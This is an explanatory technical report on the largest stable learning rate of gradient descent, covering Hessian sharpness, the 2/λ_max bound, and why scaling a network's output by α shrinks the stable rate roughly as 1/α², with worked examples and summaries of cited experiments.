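# The largest stable learning rate of gradient descent, and how scaling a model's output changes it

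## What are the learning rate, the sharpness and the output scale?

Gradient descent is the basic procedure for training neural networks. It starts from some setting of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and repeatedly changes them in the direction that locally reduces the network's error fastest, often for many thousands of steps. The learning rate controls how large each change is. Too small a rate wastes computation, while too large a rate makes the parameters overshoot. Beyond a certain limit, the overshoot grows at every step and training diverges.

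The largest stable learning rate depends on the curvature of the error as a function of the parameters. One of the simplest things that affects this curvature is a constant that multiplies the network's output. In simple cases, doubling the constant cuts the largest stable learning rate to a quarter, but the relation is more complicated in real networks.

The relation matters because few settings affect training as much as the learning rate. For instance, *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) found performance strongly sensitive only to the learning rate and the regularisation scheme, the measures that discourage overfitting. The relation also matters because experimenters often raise or lower the output constant to change how a network learns, and they can misread the result if they handle the learning rate wrongly.

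### The model, the loss and the update

A model is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, say an image, into an output. The symbol θ stands for the whole list of parameters, which may hold two numbers or many billions. The training data consist of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each with a desired answer y. A function ℓ measures the error on one example, and the training loss L is the average error over all of them:

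L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The gradient, written ∇L(θ), is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. Taken together, these slopes point in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent goes the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate. Many papers call it the step size, which is slightly misleading because the length of a step is η times the length of the gradient. The same η therefore gives longer steps where the loss is steeper.

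Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that anyone can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. The difficulty is understanding how these quantities interact. Practitioners also rarely compute the gradient over all the data. They estimate it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch, in a procedure known as stochastic gradient descent. The theory is simplest for full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every step.

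### Curvature as a valley

The loss of a model with two parameters can be pictured as a landscape, where the parameters give the position and the loss gives the height. Suppose the landscape is a long valley with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently towards the lowest point. Gradient descent uses the same learning rate across the valley and along it, so a rate large enough for good progress along the floor may make the parameters jump from one wall to the other.

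The Hessian, H, puts numbers on this picture. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the slope in parameter i changes as parameter j moves. Take a loss with two parameters a and b and the Hessian

H = [10.5 9.5; 9.5 10.5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Moving a alone, or b alone, meets a curvature of 10.5. Moving both upwards together meets a curvature of 20, and moving one up while the other goes down by the same amount meets a curvature of only 1. The valley runs diagonally across the map, so neither parameter on its own reveals how steep its walls are.

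Those two diagonal directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The stretching factors, 20 and 1, are its eigenvalues, and each is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. A Hessian always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so a network with a million parameters has a million of them. The loss may be almost flat along some eigenvectors, and it curves downwards along those with negative eigenvalues.

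The sharpness, λ_max, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the training loss. This report uses the word only in that sense, following Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, who claim no connection between the eigenvalue and generalisation (performance on data outside the training set). Other researchers have used the word for various quantities that they do connect with generalisation.

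The Hessian earns its place through the second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss after a small change δ in the parameters:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The formula adds the loss at θ, the slope times the distance from θ, and half the curvature times the distance squared. It is exact if the loss is quadratic, as in the example with a and b. For a neural network, it is accurate only close to θ. So the loss near any point looks like a quadratic surface, and mathematicians completely understand gradient descent on quadratic surfaces.

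What they know comes down to one inequality. On a quadratic valley, gradient descent with a constant learning rate converges only if

η < 2/λ_max

This stability bound can also be written as λ_max < 2/η, which is more convenient when the learning rate stays fixed and the curvature changes. Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with a valley whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1, like the one above, so the limit is 2/20 = 0.1. At η = 0.09 the parameters settle in both directions. At η = 0.11 they still settle along the shallow direction, but they swing back and forth across the valley by a growing amount, so the run diverges. The shallow direction alone would have allowed any rate below 2, but a single steep direction is enough to lower the limit for all directions, even when there are millions.

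### How the bound entered neural-network research

The mathematics is older than its use in neural networks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites a 1970 work by Ortega and Rheinboldt for the quadratic case. The paper is part of ongoing work on how the sharpness approaches 2/η in practice.

*Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* (Le Cun, Kanter and Solla, 1990) applied this reasoning to a single linear unit, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs. Its loss is exactly quadratic, and its Hessian is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The paper showed that the weights converge along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λⱼ if η is between 0 and 2/λⱼ, and that they converge in a single step if η equals 1/λⱼ. If the inputs have a nonzero average, one eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which forces a smaller learning rate for every weight. Subtracting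 the average from each input removes the problem. The same argument explained why, as practitioners had already noticed, networks trained faster when their units output both positive and negative values than when they output only positive ones.

Unlike a single linear unit, a working network usually has a Hessian too big to write down. A network with 23,860 weights, small even by the standards of 1992, has a Hessian with about 569 million entries. LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter (1992), in *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, found a way to get the largest eigenvalue without writing out the Hessian. They called the choice of learning rate one of the most crucial and expert-intensive parts of neural-network learning, and they wanted a recipe for it.

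By Taylor expansion, if the weights move a small distance in some direction, the change in the gradient divided by that distance is approximately the Hessian times the direction. The method rescales this result to length one, uses it as the next direction, and repeats. Repeated multiplication by a matrix turns almost any starting direction towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in size, and the length of the result before rescaling approaches the size of that eigenvalue. Over the whole training set, this would have taken about as much computation as 20 passes through the data. LeCun and colleagues replaced the full gradient with a running average over single examples, which reduced the computation to a fraction of one pass. They then set η to 1/λ_max, half the largest rate that converges, as a safe and nearly optimal choice.

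They tested the recipe on images of handwritten digits. One of their networks had 1,278 parameters, few enough to compute the entire Hessian, and the shortcut's result was within one percent of the full calculation. Fewer than 200 examples were enough for an estimate accurate to ten percent. When they trained that network and a larger one over a range of learning rates, the error after one to five passes through the data was lowest near the predicted rate. The small network's largest eigenvalue was between 80 and 250 depending on its initial weights, so 2/λ_max was between 0.008 and 0.025.

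This is good evidence that the top eigenvalue is a useful guide, though the match with theory is less exact than it appears. LeCun and colleagues trained on one example at a time, whereas the bound applies to the full gradient. They also found that the best rate changed only slightly early in training, which they took as support for measuring the curvature once, at the start. But later measurements over whole training runs show that the sharpness of many networks rises far above its initial value.

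Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, soon removed the approximation with a method that computes the exact product of the Hessian and any vector without storing the matrix. These products are still the usual way to measure the sharpness of a large network.

### The output scale

Suppose that a fixed constant α multiplies the model's output before the loss compares it with the answer. The error on one example becomes

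ℓ(α f(x; θ), y)

and α is the output scale. Training adjusts θ and leaves α alone. What the constant does depends on the loss, and two losses cover most of practice.

Squared error is a suitable loss for numerical targets. When the model's output f(x; θ) is multiplied by a scale α, the loss on an example with target y is ½(α f(x; θ) − y)². To match a target of 1, the unscaled model must output 1 if α is 1, but only 0.01 if α is 100. A large scale therefore lets small changes in the parameters produce large changes in the prediction.

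Cross-entropy suits the choice among categories, and developers of language models use it to train them to predict the next word or word fragment. The model gives each category k a score fₖ, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(α fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(α fⱼ)

and the loss is −log p for the correct category. Take three categories with logits 2, 1 and 0. At α = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At α = 0.1 they are nearly even, at 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and at α = 10 the first category takes more than 99.99 percent. The ranking never changes, but the loss and its gradient change a great deal.

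Output scales go by several names, and the simplest is an explicit multiplier, α. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) introduced one in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* to show that almost any model whose initial output is near zero can fit its data while its parameters barely move, so that it behaves like a linear approximation of itself throughout training. They called this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the network's internal features change substantially. Simon and colleagues reproduced one of the paper's experiments, in which a network with 200 hidden units was trained to imitate a network with three. At α = 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three target units. At α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. Some released language models also have explicit multipliers. For example, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*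 lists one for a Cohere model, with a default of 0.0625.

In classification, the same constant is often expressed as a temperature. Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues (2020), in *Temperature check*, write the softmax with an inverse temperature β = 1/T, which has exactly the same role as α. Practitioners commonly leave β at one, but Agarwala and colleagues found that the best value was often far from one and varied with the architecture.

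The normalisation of the last layer can also set the output scale. A network whose last hidden layer has m units adds up m contributions, and some factor has to limit the size of the sum. A factor of 1/√m leads very wide networks towards lazy training, while 1/m keeps their training rich, as Simon and colleagues explain. At a width of 10,000 the two factors differ a hundredfold, and someone who picks one may not realise they are choosing an output scale.

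Changing the size of the initial weights also changes the output scale. In a network built only from weight matrices and rectified linear units (which pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero), with no added constants, multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies the output by c once per layer. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network therefore multiplies its output by eight. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) multiplied all the initial parameters by a factor between 0.001 and 2 to move networks between the rich and lazy regimes. It called this factor γ, but *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) and other papers use γ for the inverse of the output scale, 1/α, so a large γ means a large output in the first paper and a small output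 in the second.

The output scale α also multiplies the network's output before training. An untrained network that outputs 0.5 starts at 50 when α is 100, far from typical targets. Atanasov and colleagues avoid this by centring the network, which means subtracting the output of a frozen copy of the initial network, so the scaled output starts at zero for every α.

The choice of learning rate can reverse the effect of the output scale. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, by Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. A larger output scale delayed the improvement on new data when they divided the learning rate by α², but brought it forward when they held the learning rate fixed.

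The division by α² comes from the claim that multiplying the output by α multiplies the main part of the Hessian, and so usually the sharpness, by α². Under the stability bound, the largest stable learning rate then shrinks as 1/α². If a network has a sharpness of 20 at α = 1, its limit is 0.1. At α = 3, the sharpness would be 180 and the limit about 0.011.

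## Why does gradient descent diverge above two over the largest Hessian eigenvalue?

Gradient descent diverges above the bound because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. In a quadratic valley, the slope is proportional to the distance from the bottom, so each step covers a fixed multiple of that distance. If the multiple is below one, the parameters stop short of the bottom. If it is between one and two, they land on the opposite wall, closer to the bottom than before. If it is above two, they land farther away, where the slope is steeper, so the next step is longer.

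### One parameter

Take a loss with a single parameter x, curvature λ > 0 and its lowest point at x*:

L(x) = ½ λ (x − x*)²

The slope at x is λ(x − x*), so one update turns x into x − ηλ(x − x*). Subtracting x* from both gives the new error in terms of the old one:

(new x) − x* = (1 − ηλ)(x − x*)

Every step multiplies the error by the same number, 1 − ηλ, so after t steps the error is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. It shrinks to zero only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which means that η lies between 0 and 2/λ. For a curvature of 20 and a starting error of 1, the possibilities look like this:

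| Learning rate η | Factor 1 − 20η | Error after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 | smooth decay |
| 0.05 (= 1/λ) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | converges in one step |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | −0.8, 0.64, −0.512 | shrinking oscillation |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | −1.2, 1.44, −1.728 | growing oscillation |

At exactly 0.1 the factor is −1, and x jumps for ever between two points of equal height.

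The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so each step multiplies the loss by (1 − ηλ)². With λ = 20 and η = 0.11, the loss grows by 44 percent per step and reaches 38 times its starting value after ten steps. The sign of 1 − ηλ doesn't affect the loss, so runs at η = 0.01 (where 1 − ηλ = 0.8) and η = 0.09 (where it is −0.8) have identical loss curves, although the first stays on one side of the valley and the second crosses it at every step.

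### Many parameters

With many parameters, the loss is L(θ) = ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*), and the same algebra gives

(new θ) − θ* = (I − ηH)(θ − θ*)

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix H mixes the parameters, so the error in one leaks into the others. Take the Hessian from the previous section, [10.5 9.5; 9.5 10.5]. Suppose that a is 1 above its best value and b is exactly right. One step at η = 0.11 leaves a at −0.155 and b at −1.045 relative to their best values. The parameter that had no error now has more than the other one started with.

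The pattern becomes simple along the eigenvectors. Let qⱼ be an eigenvector of length one with eigenvalue λⱼ, and let cⱼ = qⱼ·(θ − θ*) be the part of the error that points along it. Since H only stretches qⱼ, without turning it, the update becomes

(new cⱼ) = (1 − ηλⱼ) cⱼ

and no other part of the error enters the formula. A problem with a million parameters is therefore a million separate one-parameter problems, but they all share one learning rate. If every eigenvalue is positive, all the parts shrink only if η is below 2/λⱼ for every j, and the largest eigenvalue sets the tightest limit.

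In the valley that Cohen and colleagues use, with eigenvalues 20 and 1, each step at η = 0.09 multiplies the error by −0.8 in the steep direction and 0.91 in the shallow one. After 25 steps, less than half a percent of the steep error and about 9 percent of the shallow error remain. At η = 0.11 the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, so after 25 steps the shallow error has shrunk to about 5 percent of its initial size, while the steep error has grown 95-fold.

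### Flat directions, negative curvature and lucky starts

An eigenvalue of zero gives a factor of 1 at any learning rate. The error along that direction never shrinks, but it doesn't affect the loss, which is constant in that direction.

A negative eigenvalue λ makes the factor 1 − ηλ greater than 1 for every positive learning rate η, so the parameters move away downhill without oscillating. A learning rate below 2/λ_max therefore guarantees convergence only if the quadratic has no negative eigenvalues. In training, this instability is useful because it carries the parameters away from saddle points, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others.

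The one exception to divergence above the bound is a starting error with no component along the top eigenvector, because cⱼ is then zero and stays zero when multiplied by −1.2. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* that this has probability zero under any typical random initialisation. Even if it did happen, rounding on a computer would introduce an error along that eigenvector. At a factor of −1.2, an error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error, grows to 1 in roughly 200 steps.

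### The fastest constant learning rate

The bound separates rates that converge from rates that do not, but it leaves open which rate is best. On a quadratic whose eigenvalues are all positive, the slowest part of the error eventually determines the speed. That part belongs either to the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, whose factor is close to 1 when η is small, or to the largest, whose factor approaches −1 when η is near the bound. Raising η speeds up the one and, past 1/λ_max, slows down the other. The best compromise makes the two factors equal in size:

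1 − ηλ_min = ηλ_max − 1, so η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min)

At this rate, each step multiplies the size of the slowest-shrinking parts of the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number. Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) describes κ as a direct measure of how badly gradient descent will do. If κ is 1, the loss surface is a round bowl and one step reaches the minimum. With eigenvalues 20 and 1, the best rate is 2/21, or about 0.095, and cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 46 steps. With κ = 1,000, the same reduction takes about 2,300 steps.

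When κ is large, the best learning rate is close to the bound, so the fastest stable run is close to diverging. This is why LeCun and colleagues recommended 1/λ_max as a safe choice. In the example, that rate is 0.05, and the hundredfold reduction takes about 90 steps instead of 46. In general, the safer rate requires at most about twice as many steps. If there are flat directions, λ_min in these formulas should be the smallest positive eigenvalue.

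Neural-network losses are not quadratic, but researchers still use 2/η to reason about them. They make three claims that are easy to confuse, about the curvature over the entire loss, at the minimum where training might end, and at the current parameters.

### If the curvature is bounded everywhere, the loss falls at every step

This claim is the descent lemma. If the curvature is at most K in size in every direction at every point, the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved. Farina (2025) gives the standard proof in *Gradient descent and descent lemmas*, a set of MIT lecture notes.

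Move in a straight line from θ to θ + δ. After a fraction s of the way, the gradient differs from the starting gradient by at most Ks‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The loss is therefore changing at a rate of at most ∇L(θ)·δ + Ks‖δ‖². Adding this up from s = 0 to s = 1 gives

L(θ + δ) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·δ + ½K‖δ‖²

This is the Taylor expansion with the worst possible curvature in place of the Hessian, and it holds at any distance. A gradient step has δ = −η∇L(θ), so

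L(new θ) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηK/2)‖∇L(θ)‖²

If η < 2/K, the bracket is positive and the loss falls at every step until the gradient is zero. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/K. If the loss has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling by a fixed amount, so the gradient must eventually become small. This holds even if the loss is not convex (bowl-shaped). The final loss may still be high, since the gradient is also small on a plateau.

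For most neural networks, no such K exists. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, use an example with two weights. The network multiplies its input by θ₂ and then by θ₁, and the only training example asks it to turn 1 into 1. The loss is

L(θ₁, θ₂) = ½(1 − θ₁θ₂)²

Even this tiny network has no learning rate that is stable at all parameter values, because the curvature of its loss in the θ₂ direction is θ₁², which grows without limit as θ₁ grows.

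The proof uses the curvature only on the line segment between the old parameters and the new ones, so a local version also holds. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, define "stableness" as η times the largest sharpness on that segment. If the stableness is at most 2, the step does not increase the loss.

The sharpness at the current point alone is not enough to tell whether gradient descent will converge. For example, on the loss |x| with η = 0.1 and a start at 0.025, gradient descent moves to −0.075, then back to 0.025, and keeps alternating between these two points. The sharpness is zero at both, but every step crosses the kink at zero, where the curvature is infinite. Networks with rectified linear units have kinks like this too.

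### If a minimum is too sharp, gradient descent does not settle there

Gradient descent started exactly at a minimum stays there, because the gradient is zero. If it starts slightly away from the minimum, the loss is almost quadratic, and each step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by approximately I − ηH, where H is the Hessian at the minimum. If the largest eigenvalue of H exceeds 2/η, the part of the displacement along the top eigenvector grows, however small it is at first.

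The minima of the two-weight network form the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1, where the loss is zero and every point represents the same function. The Hessian has eigenvalue 0 along the curve and θ₁² + θ₂² perpendicular to it, so the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and about 9.1 at (3, ⅓). At η = 0.4 the limit 2/η is 5, so of these three minima only (3, ⅓) is unstable. Above η = 1 the limit falls below 2, the lowest sharpness on the curve, so every minimum is unstable.

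Suppose training with η = 0.4 starts from (3, 0.34), right next to the sharp minimum. The size of the output error grows from 0.02 to 0.05, 0.14, 0.37 and 0.96 over four steps, close to the predicted factor of 1 − 0.4 × 9.1, or −2.6, per step. The weights move far from where they began and, within ten steps, settle near (−0.84, −1.19), another minimum, where the sharpness is about 2.1. *Product-Stability* (2026) describes the same instability for other losses that depend on a product of two weights, where gradient descent does not converge to an overly sharp minimum even when it starts arbitrarily close to it.

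The flat direction along the curve does not affect stability. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) includes a theorem showing that the stability of such a minimum depends only on the directions perpendicular to the set of minima. Gradient descent near a stable minimum may end at a neighbouring one, which has the same loss. This matters because large networks have many flat directions. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar cite a theorem by Cooper on wide networks with smooth activations, in which the minima form a surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of training examples.

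Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) proved the general result in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*. If every stationary point (a point with zero gradient) in a region has either a sharpness above 2/η or a negative eigenvalue, gradient descent converges to none of them, except from a set of starting points with zero volume. They first show that gradient descent can stay close to an unstable point forever only from positions on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. They then show that the starting points that reach such a surface after any given number of steps also have zero volume, as does the union of these sets over all numbers of steps.

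That second step requires that one update never map a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume. This condition fails in the one-step case above, where η = 1/λ sends every starting point to the minimum. Ahn and colleagues assumed the condition, and Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar later proved that it holds for linear networks (networks without activation functions) under squared error.

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, had earlier turned the idea into a test for real networks. They call a minimum linearly stable if, on the quadratic approximation around it, the expected squared error never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value. For full-batch gradient descent, this means a sharpness of at most 2/η. They trained two networks to nearly zero loss, each on 1,000 images, and measured the sharpness where training ended.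 One learned to classify items of clothing (FashionMNIST), and the other learned to tell aeroplanes from cars (CIFAR-10). The averages over five runs were:

| η | Limit 2/η | Clothing network | Aeroplane and car network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 | 53.5 | 198.9 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 39.3 | 39.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.6 | 19.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | diverged |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | diverged |

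No average sharpness exceeds the limit, as the theory predicts, but the theory does not explain why most of the averages are just below it. Wu and colleagues guessed that this happens because sharp minima greatly outnumber flat ones. They also took networks trained on clothing images at η = 0.1, with a sharpness just under 20, and continued training them at 0.3 and 0.5, where the limits are about 6.7 and 4. As predicted, gradient descent left the minima in both cases.

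The 2/λ_max test fails if the Hessian vanishes at the minimum. For example, the loss ¼x⁴ has zero curvature at x = 0, so 2/λ_max is infinite. But each step multiplies x by 1 − ηx², so gradient descent with any learning rate η converges only from starting points within √(2/η) of zero. Wu and colleagues used squared error in their experiments because, they report, the Hessian also vanishes for classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

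### If the current point is too sharp, only the local quadratic model diverges

During training, the parameters are usually not near a minimum. If the sharpness at the current point is above 2/η, gradient descent would diverge on the quadratic approximation there, but the real loss may have a different shape a short distance away.

Ahn and colleagues illustrate this threshold with the quadratic 20θ₁² + θ₂². Its sharpness is 40, so the learning rate limit is 2/40, and gradient descent diverges at η = 2/39. They then apply tanh to the whole loss, which barely changes it near the minimum but flattens it farther out. At the same learning rate, the minimum is still unstable, but the parameters no longer diverge because the gradient shrinks with distance from the minimum. Neural networks often train successfully with a sharpness slightly above 2/η, so exceeding this threshold doesn't prove that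 a run will fail.

Even on an exact quadratic, divergence can take time to show. The earlier valley with eigenvalues 20 and 1 is an example when η = 0.11 and the error starts at 1 in the shallow direction and 0.001 in the steep one. The loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.014 over the first 17 steps as the shallow error shrinks. The steep error grows at every step, however, and after that it makes the loss rise without limit. A falling loss early in a run is therefore weak evidence that the learning rate is below the bound.

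### What the derivation assumes

The derivation of 2/λ_max assumes constant curvature, so the same factor applies at every step. In the two-weight network, the sharpness fell from about 9 to about 2 within ten steps, and the factor changed with it.

The bound also assumes a constant learning rate. In the valley with eigenvalues 20 and 1, a step at η = 0.05 removes the steep error, and a second step at η = 1 removes the shallow error. These two steps reach the minimum exactly, even though the second rate is ten times the bound. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, changes the update and therefore the threshold.

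Finally, the derivation assumes exact gradients, and training on one random example at a time can be unstable at smaller learning rates. Wu and colleagues constructed a loss that averages two examples and has two minima, both with curvature 2, so full-batch gradient descent is stable at both for any η below 1. Each example has curvature 2 at the first minimum, but the curvatures are 0.2 and 3.8 at the second. With one randomly chosen example per step at η = 0.7, each step multiplies the error near the second minimum by either 0.86 or −1.66, and the squared error grows by 75 percent per step on average. In their runs, full-batch gradient descent stayed at the second minimum, while training on single examples always left it for the first.

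## Why does scaling the output by α divide the admissible learning rate by α squared?

Scaling the output by α makes the gradient α times as large, so a step at a given learning rate moves the parameters α times as far. It also makes any given change in the parameters move the output α times as far. One step therefore moves the prediction α² times as far, and the learning rate must be divided by α² to keep the overshoot the same.

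This argument covers the larger of the Hessian's two parts. The smaller part grows only in proportion to α, and the inverse-square law is accurate when that part is negligible.

### Differentiating twice

Take a model with one number as its output, and write ℓ′ and ℓ″ for the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scaled output αf. By the chain rule, the gradient of ℓ(αf, y) in the parameters is α ℓ′ ∇f. Both ℓ′ and ∇f change as the parameters move, so differentiating again gives two terms. Averaged over the n training examples, they are

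H = α² · (1/n) Σ ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + α · (1/n) Σ ℓ′ ∇²f

The first is the Gauss-Newton term. The entry of ∇f ∇fᵀ in row i and column j is the product of the output's slopes in parameters i and j. Both factors of α arise because the slope of αf is α times the slope of f. One was already in the gradient, and differentiating ℓ′(αf) produces the other.

The second term, the residual term, comes from the curvature of the model with ℓ′ held fixed, so it has only one factor of α, the one already in the gradient. Under squared error, ℓ″ is 1 and ℓ′ is the error αf − y, so the residual term is zero wherever the model fits the data exactly.

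In practice the Gauss-Newton term usually dominates the Hessian. Cohen and colleagues tracked both matrices while a network learned to tell aeroplanes from cars, and the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton term closely approximated the sharpness. Atanasov and colleagues measured the top 20 Hessian eigenvalues after training at many output scales and found that the sharpness grew as α² for large α.

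The Gauss-Newton term has a smaller twin that is often easier to work with. Let K be the n × n matrix whose entries are the inner products ∇f(xᵢ)·∇f(xⱼ) for all pairs of training inputs. This is the tangent kernel, and it measures how much a gradient step on one example changes the output on another. Under squared error, a small step changes the scaled predictions by

−η (α²/n) K e

where e is the list of errors. The matrix (α²/n)K has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gauss-Newton term, so the stability bound can be read off from the predictions alone: η must be below 2n divided by α² times the largest eigenvalue of K.

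### The linear model, where the law is exact

If the model is linear in its parameters, ∇²f is zero and only the Gauss-Newton term remains. The simplest case has one parameter and one target:

L(θ) = ½ (αθ − y)²

The second derivative of the loss is α², so the limit on the learning rate is 2/α². This limit is 2 at α = 1, 0.02 at α = 10 and 200 at α = 0.1.

Now set η = η₀/α², with the same η₀ for every α. The update is θ ← θ − (η₀/α)(αθ − y). Multiplying both sides by α turns it into an update of the prediction p = αθ:

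p ← p − η₀ (p − y)

The scale has dropped out. With y = 1, η₀ = 0.5 and a start at θ = 0, the first three steps are:

| α | η | Prediction p | Parameter θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | 5, 7.5, 8.75 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 | 0.05, 0.075, 0.0875 |

Each step has a gradient α times larger and a learning rate α² times smaller, so the parameter moves a distance proportional to 1/α. The predictions still follow the same path.

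*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) justifies dividing by α² on the grounds that this makes the output's initial speed independent of α. Without the division, the learning rate is too high for networks with a large α, and networks with a small α take too long to train. At extreme scales, however, the steps can become too small. In *Unintended Effects on Adaptive Learning Rate for Training Neural Network*, Kanoh and Sugiyama (2021) found runs with a large α and a small η in which the parameters never changed, because each update was lost to rounding even in double precision.

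### Why the output should start at zero

A model that is not linear in its parameters has a residual term whose size depends on the error. An example is the two-weight network from the previous section, f = θ₁θ₂, started at θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 with a target of 1. Centring the network makes its prediction α(θ₁θ₂ − 1), which begins at zero.

At the start, the Gauss-Newton term has eigenvalue 2α² in the direction where both weights increase together, and the residual term subtracts α from it. From there, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) reaches a minimum where the residual term is zero and the sharpness is 2α² + 2α.

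| α | Sharpness at the start | Sharpness at the minimum | Largest stable α²η, start and minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 and 0.5 |
| 10 | 190 | 220 | 1.05 and 0.91 |
| 100 | 19,900 | 20,200 | 1.005 and 0.990 |

From α = 1 to α = 10, the initial sharpness grows 190-fold, nearly double the 100-fold growth implied by the α² law. From α = 10 to α = 100, it grows 105-fold, close to the expected 100. The gap between the sharpness at the start and end of training also narrows, from a factor of four to 1.5 percent.

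Without centring, the same network at α = 100 outputs 100 when the target is 1, so the initial loss is about 4,900 instead of 0.5. The error now grows with α, and the residual term multiplies it by another factor of α, so this term also grows as α². It supplies about a third of the initial sharpness of 29,900, and raising α further doesn't make it negligible. Training then has to reduce the product of the weights from 1 to 0.01. If the two weights shrink together, the sharpness at the minimum is 200, about 150 times lower than at the start, so a learning rate small enough to be stable at first is much smaller than necessary later.

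Centring subtracts a constant from the output, so it changes the error but not ∇f or ∇²f. For networks with one hidden layer, Chizat and colleagues also use a different method, creating the hidden units in pairs with identical input weights and opposite output weights so that their contributions cancel at the start.

Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, trained networks on images of clothing with and without centring. Centring made no difference for α around one or smaller, but for α much larger than one, the uncentred networks did not converge. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, attributes this failure to initial outputs that blow up. Under cross-entropy, a large initial output also delays learning. Agarwala and colleagues found that if ηα² is fixed, this delay grows roughly in proportion to the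 size of the initial scaled logits.

### Scaling the loss or the weights instead

Multiplying the loss by a constant c multiplies the gradient and the whole Hessian by c, so the largest stable learning rate is divided by c, rather than by c² as when scaling the output. Gradient descent on cL with learning rate η takes exactly the same steps as gradient descent on L with learning rate cη.

Multiplying the output changes the problem itself, because the two parts of the Hessian grow by different factors and the parameters have less far to travel to reach the targets. Multiplying the loss by 100 and dividing η by 100 leaves gradient descent's steps unchanged. If the output of the linear model is multiplied by 10 instead, and η is again divided by 100, the predictions stay on the same path but the parameter moves a tenth as far.

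This explains a factor that appears throughout the literature. Chizat and colleagues minimise

(1/α²) · R(αf)

where R is the training loss as a function of the model's outputs. Running gradient descent on this objective with learning rate η₀ is the same as running it on R(αf) with η₀/α². So the factor on the loss and the smaller learning rate are one correction written in two places, and applying both would divide by α⁴. At α = 10 that makes training a hundred times slower than intended. (The equivalence is for plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers rescale the gradient themselves, which breaks it.)

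Experiments by Chizat and colleagues with VGG-11, an image classifier, support the rule. They trained centred copies of the network with this objective for values of α from 1 to 10⁷, trying powers of ten from 0.001 to 1,000 for η₀. The best test accuracy came at η₀ = 1 for every α, so the best learning rate on the unscaled loss fell by a factor of about 10¹⁴ between the smallest and largest α. They tried only powers of ten, so they could not have detected a modest departure from the rule.

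Kanoh and Sugiyama also divided the loss by α², but argued that the largest workable learning rate should then grow in proportion to α, because scaling the output multiplies the model's second derivatives by α. This reasoning includes only the residual term, which shrinks as 1/α. The Gauss-Newton term does not depend on α, so the limit levels off once α is large. Their argument can hold only where the residual term dominates, as it may at small α.

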